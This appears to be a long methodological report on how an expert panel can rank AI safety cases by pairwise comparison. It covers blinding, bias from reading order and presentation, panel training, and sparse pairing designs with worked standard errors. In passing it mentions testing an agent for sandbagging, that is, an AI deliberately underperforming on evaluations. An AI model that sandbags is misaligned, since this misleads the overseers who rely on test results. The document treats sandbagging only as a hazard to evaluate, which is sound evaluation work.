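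A safety case might report that the agent failed 37 of 40 intrusion tasks when the logs show that ten of the runs crashed before the agent could try. A reviewer with one hour per case has no time to find this. Someone outside the panel could check each case's main figures against the logs beforehand and give all reviewers the same short note on any discrepancies. If some logs are too sensitive to show to outside reviewers, the organisers should restrict access in the same way for all eight cases.

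Length is harder to equalise. If one case has 20 pages and another has 60, a reviewer with an hour for each can spend three minutes on a page of the first and one minute on a page of the second. The longer case may deal with more hazards, or its detail may make a weak argument harder to notice. Before anyone starts writing, the organisers could limit the main text to, say, 25 pages and allow appendices that reviewers may consult. If the cases already exist, each team should shorten its own, because an outsider might cut a step that the argument needs. Giving reviewers more time for the longer case would be fairer to its authors, but would also reward them for writing more.

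### Hiding who wrote each case

Removing names, logos and file details is easy but often doesn't hide the author. For GDPval, OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but left style and content alone to avoid changing the work it was testing. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

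In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers could tell AI-written research proposals from human-written ones when the format was the same. They collected 32 one-page proposals, eight by researchers and 24 by AI models. All the proposals used the same template and layout, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human-written ones. Four experienced researchers still correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

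The reviewers took a very neat structure, round-number timelines and a lack of citations as signs of AI, and self-citations and odd jargon as signs of a human author. They did not apply these clues consistently, and one reviewer guessed "AI" for a proposal partly because they had already guessed "human" for two others. A reference to a particular instrument or survey could also suggest a specific institute. Similarly, a safety case can reveal its team if it cites the team's earlier work or uses an in-house name for a test.

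Recognising the author did not lead to an obvious bias in that study. Reviewers gave the human-written proposals an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI-written ones 3.51. But they were only distinguishing human authors from AI. A reviewer who recognises a safety case as a friend's or a rival's has a stronger motive to favour or penalise it.

Blinding seems to have worked better in a study by Chu and colleagues. They showed 32 clinicians, all with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports, five pairs each of one published report and one by MedCaseAgent. The clinicians said which report they thought was AI-generated and which they preferred. Of the 32, 26 (81.3%) correctly identified the AI report in three or fewer of their five pairs. Chu and colleagues point out that someone who guesses every time has an 81.25% chance of getting three or fewer right. The result therefore fits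 pure guessing, though five pairs per clinician are too few to rule out a slight ability to tell the reports apart.

It is unclear why the clinicians did worse than the physicists. Medical case reports follow a conventional format, and both reports in a pair described the same patient, so the reports may have contained fewer clues. MedCaseAgent also used a newer language model than the one used for the proposals.

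For the invented panel, a shared template and neutral names for tests would remove the easiest clues to who wrote each case. The organisers should replace names with roles instead of deleting them, because it matters whether the team or an outside evaluator tested the agent. They could also have a language model rewrite all eight cases in one style, but this can change their meaning. For example, "We could not rule out sandbagging" might become "we found no evidence of sandbagging", which is a stronger claim. Each team would therefore have to approve the rewritten version of its case.

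Even then, a reviewer may guess that the company's interpretability researchers wrote the case that relies on interpretability. Editing can't hide this, so the panel should use the last item in the instruction to measure how often it happens. Liu and colleagues had reviewers guess the author before scoring, but asking afterwards is safer because the guess is less likely to influence the choice. With eight teams, random guessing is right an eighth of the time. If reviewers do much better than that, someone should check whether they favoured the teams they recognised.

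### Features that can mislead reviewers

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested whether examiners respond to features that should not matter. They took 40 scripts from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds, marked out of 60, and made a second version of each that differed in one feature. They changed the appearance of ten scripts, for example by removing crossings-out, and the handwriting of another ten. They corrected the spelling, punctuation and grammar in a further ten. In the last ten, they replaced some wrong answers with blanks, which did not change the mark because both earn zero.

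Ten experienced examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four. None of them knew about the changes, and each saw only one version of any altered script. A statistical model related to Bradley–Terry then gave every version a score.

| Change to the script | Average change in score (log-odds) | Roughly equivalent marks | Effect size (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier appearance | +0.19 | +1.0 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
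| More readable handwriting | +0.93 | +4.7 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1.3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −1.04 | −5.2 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

Cohen's d is the size of the average change divided by how much the change varied from script to script. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Blanks made the biggest difference. A script with wrong answers would beat the same script with those answers left blank about 74% of the time, by the Bradley–Terry formula, although a marker would give both the same total.

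With only ten scripts per feature, the experiment could have missed an effect of tidiness as large as that of blanks. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of tidiness runs from about −1.3 to +1.7. The result for blanks is more secure. Chambers and Cunningham describe an earlier experiment by Tom Bramley, with chemistry scripts, in which blanks also lowered a script's position, by the equivalent of about two marks.

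Written reasons may not reveal such influences. Chambers and Cunningham warn that judges may leave out a reason they know is irrelevant, or may not know what swayed them. In the survey after the experiment, one examiner reported trying to ignore the handwriting, but the scores suggest that the examiners as a group did not succeed.

Safety cases can have gaps similar to these blanks. Suppose team C writes, "We did not test for sandbagging," while team D describes a test so weak that it shows almost nothing. Neither team has given real grounds for believing that the agent is not sandbagging, but C's statement is more useful to the developer because it identifies the gap. If reviewers treat that statement as the examiners treated blanks, D will win, and teams will learn to fill gaps with weak material. The organisers could require every case to include a section on known gaps, so that an honest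 team does not stand out for having one.

Polish may also mislead the panel. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions, mostly about layout, such as converting every page to an image and looking for cut-off text, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, because the instructions also told the model to check that it had done what the task asked. Still, a team with a good designer could probably gain a little from better layout.

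Chambers and Cunningham did not alter diagrams or length, so the influence of these features is more speculative. A diagram that links the main claim to the evidence can help a reviewer notice a missing step. It can also make a weak inference look solid, because an arrow looks the same whether the reasoning is good or bad. As a precaution, the same person can draw a diagram for every case, using only the steps in the text. A long case may look more thorough than it is, and a tired reviewer may mistake the number of tests for their quality. Asking reviewers to name the step that decided their choice, with its page number, makes it harder for them to rely on a general impression.

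### Choosing and training the panel

Judging the eight cases takes several kinds of knowledge. The panel might consist of three specialists in testing AI models, three security engineers, and two people who have worked on safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Chambers and Cunningham cite a study of academic writing in which individual judges considered different aspects of quality but together covered every relevant one. This supports using a mixed panel, provided that reviewers from each specialty see every case.

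If reviewers on the invented panel always judge from fresh reading, seven different people judge each case and only one reviewer does not judge it. Since each field has at least two reviewers, someone from every field reads every case. But a security flaw that only one reviewer can see may affect only one of the seven judgements, and so may barely change the ranking. The organisers should therefore read the answers about fatal gaps separately from the ranking.

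Nobody who helped write one of the cases should review any of them, including those by other teams. If a member of team A judges B against C, and B is A's strongest rival, a vote for C improves A's chances of coming first. Managers whose bonuses depend on the launch date also have a conflict, even if they have no favourite among the eight cases. An outside evaluator who sells a particular kind of test may prefer cases that rely on it. If a small company can't find eight qualified people without such interests, it should at least record the interests and check whether the ranking changes without those reviewers' judgements.

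Experts do not always compare documents the way the organisers intend. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* reports that three of the ten examiners in the altered-script experiment re-marked the scripts despite their instructions, and that one of them decided purely by the totals. A safety auditor who has worked with checklists for years could easily do the same. The article recommends training that includes practice, feedback and discussion.

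Practice pairs should not include any of the eight cases, because reviewers should first see those during the real judgements. A full-length practice pair would take the panel 16 hours, more than a quarter of the time it will spend on the real judgements. Short extracts from older safety cases, at 15 minutes each, would be more practical. The organisers could take one sound extract and make a second version with a better layout and a broken step in the argument. A reviewer who prefers the second version then gets useful feedback, and there is no dispute about the right answer. If the practice pairs have no planted fault, the trainer's own taste may become the standard for the whole panel.

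Reviewers should work alone during the real judgements. If a respected security engineer tells the others that case F is hopeless, their remaining judgements of F will partly repeat that opinion, but the model will treat them as independent evidence. Once all 28 judgements are in, the panel can discuss the close pairs and any gap that a reviewer thought fatal. Reviewers may change their minds after hearing about a flaw they had missed. The organisers should keep the original choices and record any changes separately, so that the developer can see whether a new ranking reflects a newly discovered flaw or the influence of one persuasive reviewer.

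## Choosing which pairs to compare

Once the documents and the panel are ready, the organisers decide which pairs the reviewers will judge, and how often. With eight safety cases, they could use all 28 pairs. But the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n documents, grows roughly with the square of n, so 20 cases make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. At two hours per fresh pair, judging every pair of 40 cases once would take 1,560 hours.

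Even eight cases take a long time to compare if the panel wants more than one opinion on each pair. Four judgements on each of the 28 pairs make 112 judgements. If reviewers read both cases for every judgement, that takes 224 hours, or 28 hours per reviewer, most of it spent rereading.

A sparse design saves some of this work, but how much accuracy the panel loses depends on which pairs it leaves out.

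### Linking every document

A comparison graph shows the plan as a dot for each document and a line for each pair that the panel judges. A sparse design works only if the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots. Suppose the panel compares A, B, C and D only with each other, and E, F, G and H only with each other. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to the scores of A, B, C and D would not change how well it fits the panel's choices. The panel would therefore have two rankings of four cases and no way to merge them.

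Before fitting their model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a program to check whether any items were cut off from the rest. This kind of check starts at one item, marks everything compared with it, then marks everything compared with those items, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. Any item still unmarked is cut off from the starting item. With eight cases, a person can do this by hand.

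One line between two halves is enough in theory but a poor plan in practice. Suppose D against E is the only pair that joins the two groups of four, and four reviewers judge it. If all four choose D, the model finds no finite gap that fits best, because a larger gap always makes a 4–0 result more likely. If three choose D, the estimated gap is 1.1 log-odds with a standard error of about 1.15, and every comparison between the two halves inherits that uncertainty. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The true value usually lies within two standard errors.)

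### What the missing pairs cost

A panel can calculate the standard error of a score difference before reading any documents. If a reviewer prefers the first document with probability p, one judgement provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in scores. For two documents of similar quality, p is about one half, so each judgement provides about a quarter of a unit. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is 1 divided by the total information. With m judgements of such a pair and no other information, the variance is therefore about 4/m.

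The model also uses indirect evidence. If reviewers have compared A with C and C with B, their choices help estimate how A compares with B. The variance of an estimate from such a chain is the sum of the variances of its comparisons. When several separate chains connect the same two documents, the precision of the combined estimate (1 divided by its variance) is the sum of the chains' precisions.

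With four judgements on each of the 28 pairs, each line has a variance of 1. A and B are connected by the direct line, which has a precision of 1, and by six routes through one other case, each with a variance of 2 and so a precision of ½. The total precision is 1 + 6 × ½ = 4, so the variance is ¼ and the standard error is 0.50.

If the panel splits the cases into two groups and compares each of A, C, E and G with each of B, D, F and H, it has 16 pairs to compare. At four judgements per pair, that takes 64 judgements and 128 hours. The panel never compares A with C directly, but four routes connect them, one through each case in the other group. Their total precision is 4 × ½ = 2, which gives a variance of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.71. For A and B, the direct line has a precision of 1, and the remaining lines together work like one route with a variance of ⅓ + 1/9 + ⅓ = 7/9. The total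 precision is therefore 1 + 9/7, which gives a variance of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.66. Averaging the variance over all 28 possible pairs and taking the square root gives a typical standard error of 0.68.

A ring has only eight pairs: A with B, B with C, and so on, ending with H and A. The same 64 judgements allow eight per pair, so each line has a variance of ½. Neighbours have a standard error of only 0.66. A and E are on opposite sides of the ring, and each of the two routes between them has four lines and a variance of 2. Combining the routes gives a variance of 1 and a standard error of 1.00. Over all pairs, the typical standard error is 0.87, even though the reviewers make as many judgements as in the two-group plan.

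If the panel spread the 64 judgements as evenly as possible over all 28 pairs, with two or three on each, the typical standard error would be 0.66, barely better than the two-group plan's 0.68. The rise from 0.50 to 0.68 therefore comes almost entirely from having 64 judgements instead of 112, not from leaving out 12 of the pairs. The two-group plan has the advantage that four people judge each pair, so the panel can see whether they agree.

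None of these figures is small compared with the differences a panel is likely to care about. For example, safety case A is 1 log-odds above B. With a standard error of 0.50, the estimate of that difference has a margin of about 1 in each direction, so even after 224 hours the panel could barely conclude that A is better than B. With one judgement per pair, as in the 56-hour plan, the standard error is 1.00, and the panel could detect only large differences.

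### Cyclic, two-group and random plans

A ring is the simplest cyclic design. To include more pairs, the organisers write the letters in a circle and compare each case with those at fixed numbers of steps away. With steps of one and two, A is compared with B, C, G and H, and there are 16 pairs with a typical standard error of 0.70. Steps of one and three give the same pairs as the two-group plan, because an odd step always pairs one of A, C, E and G with one of B, D, F and H. Cyclic plans are easy to write down, and every case takes part in the same number of judgements. But the organisers should assign the letters at random. If they order the cases by team or by type of argument, a plan with short steps will mostly compare similar cases and give little information about how the types compare.

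The two-group plan can't detect a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no three cases are all compared with one another. No single scale can represent such a loop. The plan is also risky if reviewers always read the case from the same group first, because a position effect would then look like a difference in quality between the groups.

Random pairing avoids accidental patterns, and large studies often use it, as Holmes and colleagues did with history answers. It needs constraints when there are few documents. If the organisers draw eight different pairs at random from the 28 possible pairs, there is a 47% chance that they will leave out at least one case. With 16 pairs the chance falls to about 0.5%, but some cases will still have more opponents than others. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reports that researchers often make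 the draw only partly random, so that every document appears about equally often and different assessors see it.

Xu and colleagues tested how missing pairs affect a real ranking. They used language models as judges to rank 45 other language models, which make 990 possible pairs. They then kept only a random, connected selection of the pairs and divided the same total number of comparisons among them. At the sparsest level they kept 44 pairs, the fewest that can link 45 models, and the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.613 with those from the full design.

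| Share of pairs kept | Pairs | Average opponents per model | Correlation with the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 44 | 2.0 | 0.613 |
| 8.9% | 88 | 3.9 | 0.835 |
| 13.3% | 132 | 5.9 | 0.877 |
| 26.7% | 264 | 11.7 | 0.927 |
| 35.6% | 352 | 15.6 | 0.868 |
| 44.4% | 440 | 19.6 | 0.884 |

Doubling the number of pairs from the minimum brought most of the improvement. After that the correlation rose unevenly and sometimes fell, probably because each level relied on a single random selection of pairs. The percentages do not carry over to eight safety cases, where the minimum of seven pairs is 25% of the total. The number of opponents is a better guide. Each case has four opponents in the two-group plan, about as many as in the second row, and two in a ring. This comparison is still loose, because the 45 models differed widely in quality and the judges were not people.

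### Rotating pairs and late arrivals

When a panel judges many sets of documents, it can use a different sparse plan for each. *ProReviewer* did this in its human evaluation by rotating the pairs of its five systems from paper to paper. Each system appeared twice per paper, so a paper's five pairs always formed a ring. The other five pairs form another ring, so two papers can be enough to cover all ten. Over a few dozen papers, each system is compared with every other many times, so no system's result depends on being matched with an easy set of opponents.

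A panel with one safety case per team can't rotate pairings across papers, so it can rotate them across reviewers instead. One reviewer might judge pairs from the ring with steps of one, and the next from the ring with steps of three. The panel then covers more pairs than any single reviewer does.

Two systems joined the *ProReviewer* comparison late, each with only one opponent, and their scores were less precise. On the study's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. For how actionable the reviews were, the 95% intervals were 82 to 95 points wide for the five original systems and 200 and 206 points wide for the two later ones. The later systems may have had fewer comparisons, but having only one opponent also reduces precision, because any error in that opponent's score carries over to theirs.

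Suppose a ninth team delivers safety case I after the panel has finished the two-group plan, and the panel can make 16 more judgements. If all 16 compare case I with case A, the standard error of the difference is 0.50 between I and A, but 0.87 between I and C. If the panel instead compares case I four times with each of B, D, F and H, the standard error is 0.63 for the difference between I and any of those four cases, and 0.71 for the difference between I and either A or C. The second plan is better unless the developer only wants to know whether case I is stronger than case A.

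### Letting earlier results choose the next pairs

All the plans so far are fixed in advance. A Swiss-style plan, borrowed from chess tournaments, instead works in rounds. After each round, the organisers pair documents that have done about equally well, because close pairs are more informative. A judgement between two documents that are 2 log-odds apart gives only 42% as much information as one between equals.

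*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) used such a tournament to rank mathematics problems by how relevant they are to a query problem. For each query, a language model compared 150 candidates over 20 rounds, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores. If every candidate is compared once in every round, that is 1,500 comparisons, or 13% of the 11,175 possible pairs. With fewer candidates, 20 rounds would cover a larger share of the pairs.

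A tournament saves fewer judgements when there are only eight safety cases. Four rounds of four pairs, with four judgements on each pair, use 64 judgements, as many as the two-group plan. By then each case has been compared with four of the seven others, so there has been little room to choose pairs. Each round also takes every reviewer about four hours, and nobody can start the next one until the slowest has finished. If most judgements are between cases close in rank, the estimated gap between the best and worst cases is less reliable because it depends on a chain of small gaps, as in a ring. A strong case that loses its first round by bad luck may also be paired with a weak one in the next.

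An adaptive plan picks each new pair based on all the choices so far, usually with a computer recalculating the scores as it goes. Advocates argue that this reaches a reliable scale with fewer comparisons, but it also inflates the usual estimate of reliability. It can be convenient when the items take no time to read. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, ran an adaptive survey of 3,510 American academics, who compared journals and conferences in which they would like to publish. Respondents made 46 comparisons each on average, from personal lists that averaged 13 to 18 venues depending on the field. A list of 15 venues makes 105 pairs, so 46 comparisons cover fewer than half of them. The computer could offer any pair at any moment because respondents already knew the venues.

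A computer that chooses pairs without accounting for reading time will often choose badly for a safety panel. Suppose it estimates that E and F are almost level and assigns them to a reviewer who has read neither. That comparison takes two hours. The same reviewer may have just read A and B, which are 1 log-odds apart, and comparing those would take a few minutes and give 79% as much information. An adaptive plan for long documents would have to weigh the value of each pair against the reading it requires, and no published test seems to have tried this with people.

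### How many judgements a document needs

Two meta-analyses have examined how reliability depends on the number of judgements. Their recommendations are easy to misread because researchers count judgements per document in two ways. Some divide the total number of judgements by the number of documents. Others count every judgement that includes a given document, which gives twice the figure because each judgement involves two documents. In the 56-hour plan, 28 judgements of eight cases are 3.5 per case by the first count and seven by the second.

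*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 educational assessments and used the second count. It found that a document needs to appear in 10 to 14 judgements for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Assessments by experts and by students' peers were more likely than those by novices to reach a plateau, where many extra judgements raise reliability only slightly.

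Kinnear and colleagues collected data from 101 judging sessions, about a quarter of them from outside education, and concluded that ten comparisons for every document are generally sufficient. They seem to mean that the total number of comparisons should be ten times the number of documents, so that each document takes part in about 20 judgements. The other recommendations they list vary widely. For example, one rule of thumb is 10 appearances per document, while a simulation study found that at least 41 are needed to estimate reliability accurately.

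By these standards, the 56-hour plan gives each case too few judgements, at seven. The two-group plan gives each case 16, which is enough for 0.70 but not for 0.90. Four judgements on each of the 28 pairs give each case 28, which is just inside the range for 0.90.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for safety cases. Among the 64 sessions that Kinnear and colleagues knew to be non-adaptive, the number of judgements per document explained only about 28% of the variation in the usual reliability estimate. In three of those sessions, ordinary consumers compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza. Each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, yet reliability stayed below 0.8, perhaps because people like different foods. A panel that disagrees about what counts as good evidence might have the same problem, and extra judgements would then raise reliability only slowly.

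The sets also had more than eight documents. The median session in Kinnear and colleagues' data had 40 documents, and none had fewer than 140 judgements. In the closest match, 22 mathematicians at one university and 16 at another compared the same nine proofs in separate sessions, but each group still had at least twice as many people as the invented panel. A document in a large set can be judged 20 times against 20 different documents, but a safety case in a set of eight can be compared with only seven others, so judging it more than seven times repeats some pairs. Verhavert and colleagues remark in a note that judging each pair several times might add information, but they say this should be checked.

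### Reading once and judging several pairs

The hours given so far assume that reviewers read both cases afresh for every judgement, but a reviewer can use one reading for several judgements. A reviewer who has read four cases can judge all six pairs among them, with four hours of reading instead of twelve.

A simple way to use this is to have reviewers rank packs of documents. In the study behind *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, 15 examiners tried both methods on two sets of 150 essays. Each examiner judged 100 pairs, which took 200 readings if they read everything, and ranked eight packs of ten, which took 80. Ranking a pack of ten orders 45 pairs, so the examiners ordered 5,400 pairs from 1,200 readings by ranking packs, compared with 1,500 pairs from 3,000 readings by judging pairs.

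Most of the examiners were confident in the results of both methods, and somewhat more confident in the pairs. One said it was sometimes possible to decide a pair after a paragraph or two. Essay examiners can read less this way, but a safety reviewer who stops early may miss a fatal gap on page 20. Packs of ten would be impractical because reviewers would need to keep ten hours of reading in mind, so packs of four are more realistic.

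For the eight safety cases, 14 packs of four can cover every one of the 28 pairs exactly three times:

| Reviewer | First pack | Second pack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | A, B, G, H | C, D, E, F |
| 4 | A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |
| 5 | A, C, F, H | B, D, E, G |
| 6 | A, D, E, H | B, C, F, G |
| 7 | A, D, F, G | – |
| 8 | B, C, E, H | – |

The first six reviewers each read all eight cases once, and the last two read four each. At one hour per reading, that takes 56 hours. Reading both cases afresh for each of the 84 judgements would take 168 hours.

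Ranking 14 packs of four documents produces 84 pairwise judgements, but these give less information than 84 separate ones. If a reviewer ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Six separate judgements among four documents can come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible rankings. A common statistical model treats ranking as a series of choices in which the reviewer picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Under that model, ranking four similar documents gives as much information as about 3.8 separate judgements, so the 14 packs are equivalent to about 54. The typical standard error is therefore 0.72, whereas treating all 84 judgements as separate would give 0.58.

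That is still a good bargain. The original plan of 28 fresh pairs also takes 56 hours and has a standard error of 1.00.

| Plan | Pairs covered | Judgements | Judgements per case | Reading time | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs once | 28 | 28 | 7 | 56 hours | 1.00 |
| Ring, eight times each | 8 | 64 | 16 | 128 hours | 0.87 |
| Two groups, four times each | 16 | 64 | 16 | 128 hours | 0.68 |
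| All pairs, two or three times each | 28 | 64 | 16 | 128 hours | 0.66 |
| All pairs, four times each | 28 | 112 | 28 | 224 hours | 0.50 |
| Fourteen packs of four | 28 | 84, worth about 54 | 21 | 56 hours | 0.72 |

If all eight reviewers read all eight cases, reading takes 64 hours, and judging fewer pairs doesn't reduce that. Sparse pairing helps most when reviewers can't reread or rely on notes, or when there are too many documents for anyone to read them all. In the second situation, the organisers should first decide which documents each reviewer reads, then ask for every useful comparison among those documents.

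### When one reviewer's choices depend on each other

All the standard errors in the table assume that a reviewer's reading of a case affects only one result. Suppose reviewer 1 overlooks a note in case F that ten of the agent's test runs crashed. F may then beat E, G and H in that reviewer's second pack, all because of one mistake. Under the pack plan, each case gets 21 judgements from only seven readings, so the mistake affects three of F's 21 judgements. That is the same share as in the 56-hour plan with separate pairs, where it would affect one of seven. Packs therefore don't give the mistake more weight, but they make it easier to take F's seven readings for 21 independent opinions.

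The survey of academics suggests that this matters even when nobody makes a mistake, because respondents were mostly consistent but often disagreed with each other. On average, only 3.3% of a respondent's choices contradicted the ranking that Van Buskirk and colleagues inferred from that person's own answers. The ranking inferred from the rest of the field predicted a respondent's choices correctly only 66.5% of the time in computer science and 79.2% in economics. If safety reviewers are similar, a first judgement from someone new is better evidence of what experts in general would prefer than a tenth judgement from the same person, which mostly adds detail about that person's preferences.

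In the 224-hour plan, each case is in 28 judgements, but the panel has only eight people, so most of those judgements come from someone who already has an opinion of the case, even if they reread it each time. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than 0.50, by an amount that depends on how much the reviewers disagree.

The evidence on how many people a panel needs is mixed. Kinnear and colleagues found that the number of assessors made no significant difference to reliability after accounting for the numbers of comparisons and documents. But most of their sessions had far more than eight assessors, and the weakest result came from a session with nine novices. When they repeatedly split those nine into two groups, the groups' rankings typically correlated at only 0.26. They also cite earlier advice to use at least ten assessors.

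A developer with another 56 hours to spend would therefore do better to give the same 14 packs to new reviewers than to ask the first eight for more judgements. The new reviewers need to be equally qualified, and such people may be hard to find in a field with few experts. If the developer can't find eight more, two or three who read all the cases would still give each case two or three opinions that don't depend on anyone's earlier reading.

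## How reading order changes a reviewer's choice

A reviewer has to read one case in each pair first. If a reviewer reads A in the morning and B in the afternoon and then chooses B, B may be the stronger case, or it may just be fresher in the reviewer's mind. The organisers can't tell which from the choice alone. Psychologists call an advantage for the first item primacy and an advantage for the last one recency. If most reviewers read B second and recency affects their choices, the Bradley–Terry model's estimate of B's quality will be too high.

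Order can also matter across a session and within a single document. A reviewer who has just judged two excellent cases may judge the next pair more harshly. A case that presents its weak results early and ends with its strongest tests may leave a reader more confident than the same case in reverse order. Researchers have studied order effects using materials ranging from circles on a screen to court transcripts, and their results are mixed.

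### How order could affect a choice

The first document a reviewer reads can set the standard for the second. Someone who starts with A learns which hazards a safety case for this coding agent might cover, and reads B with that list in mind. This helps A if B leaves out some of those hazards, but it helps B if B covers a hazard the reviewer never thought to look for in A.

Reading order also affects choices through memory. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite research showing that people best recall the first and last items in a series and tend to rate well-remembered items more highly. In a pair, one document is first and the other is last, so a panel can't predict from this finding alone which one will benefit. That may depend on how much time passes before the reviewer chooses.

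Reviewers may pay less attention as the day goes on, which can either hurt or help the document they read later. A tired reviewer who skims can miss a broken step in an argument as easily as a careful test.

People who give marks also avoid extreme ones at the start of a series, because they don't yet know how good the best performances will be. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that this lowers the marks of strong early performers and raises those of weak ones. They report the same avoidance of extremes in data from singing contests, figure skating and laboratory experiments, and say that gymnastics coaches exploit it by having their best performer go last. They acknowledge that some of the patterns could have other explanations, such as television producers saving the best acts for the end.

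### Choices between two short texts

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected choices from annotators who compared two AI-written answers to the same prompt. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could reject both answers but could not call a tie. When their preferences were averaged, the second answer was ahead in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, while in the rest the preferences roughly cancelled out.

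Without those undecided pairs, the second answer won 53% of the time, an advantage of 0.13 log-odds. Almost three quarters of the difference came from pairs in which reviewers judged one answer only slightly better (18.5% for the second answer, 14.8% for the first). A weak position effect would produce this pattern, because it would mostly affect close choices.

But the second answers may have been a little better. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger AI models may have written more of them. Annotators had already rated the second answer more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, but these ratings can't show whether the second answers were better, because position may have affected the ratings too.

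Showing people the same pair in both orders removes this doubt, since only the answers' positions change. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind with 75 crowd workers, who each judged 15 pairs in both orders. The workers saw a question, such as whether basil could cause an overdose of vitamin D, and a reference answer. They then opened two AI-written answers, one after the other, and chose the more coherent one. On average, workers chose the answer in the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the position for which this happened more often.

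Ordinary inconsistency could produce that entire figure. A worker who flips a coin for every judgement will choose the answer shown first both times in 25% of pairs. A worker who has no preference for either position, and picks the better answer 72% of the time, will do so in 20% of pairs, because 0.72 × 0.28 is about 0.20. To show a position effect, researchers need to find that workers choose one position both times clearly more often than the other. The workers may also have recognised pairs they had already judged and repeated their earlier choice, which would hide a position effect.

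The effect of order also seems to depend on the number of options. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, asked crowd workers to pick the most correct answer to questions about English usage from an online forum. In one version of the experiment, 270 workers saw either two or eight answers in random order. They chose the second of two answers more often than the first, but favoured answers near the top when there were eight.

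Burghardt and colleagues used mouse movements to estimate how much attention each answer received. In this version of the experiment, attention was about the same at the top of the list as at the bottom, so falling attention does not explain the preference for early answers. The researchers could not explain why the preference reversed with two answers. If reviewers on a safety panel judge separate pairs, the two-answer result is more relevant. If they rank packs of four, their task is somewhere between the two conditions, and it is hard to say which position would be favored.

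The same researchers also found a position effect on Stack Exchange, the group of websites that includes this forum. Until August 2009, its sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random, and this advantage grew with the number of answers on the page.

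Student presentations resemble safety cases more closely than one-paragraph answers do, because the audience has to take in a substantial piece of work before moving on to the next. Dery (2022), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, analysed the choices of 244 students who watched their classmates present between 8 and 12 projects per session. They graded each project on a five-step scale after its presentation. When a student gave two projects the same grade, an app prompted the student to pick the better one. Order should influence such close choices most, yet Dery found no significant preference for earlier projects (p = 0.39) or later ones (p = 0.91).

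The study is still weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Dery compared the students' rankings with randomly shuffled ones, using one percentage for each of the five grades, and those percentages varied widely. Among projects with the lowest grade, 43% of cases fitted a preference for later projects and 14% fitted a preference for earlier ones. Among projects with the highest grade, the figures were 16% and 19%. A test on such uneven numbers could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, like the one HelpSteer2 may contain.

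### What earlier documents do to later ones

Wang and Pananjady studied marks instead of paired choices. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked them to estimate each circle's rank within the whole set by placing it in one of ten bands, from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. Workers could not change their earlier answers. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders. The marks for different circles were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. The largest circle got a higher mark when it came late, and the two smallest got lower marks when they came late.

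In another experiment, 50 workers rated ten circles, and the last five were always the five largest. Workers who started with the five smallest circles gave the large ones an average mark of 8.99 out of 10. Workers who started with the same five large circles gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second.

Wang and Pananjady also cite several studies of real decisions. In figure skating, performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In court decisions and loan reviews, each decision tended to go the opposite way from the ones before it. In hiring, interviewers who had been generous to early candidates became harsher with later ones.

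Choosing in pairs cancels part of this effect, for the same reason that it cancels differences between severe and lenient reviewers. If two strong cases in the morning make a reviewer harder to please, the reviewer will judge both cases in the afternoon pair more harshly, and the choice between them need not change. Contrast within a pair exaggerates a real difference instead of reversing it. If the reviewer has just read a much weaker A, B may look better than it is, but it is still the better case.

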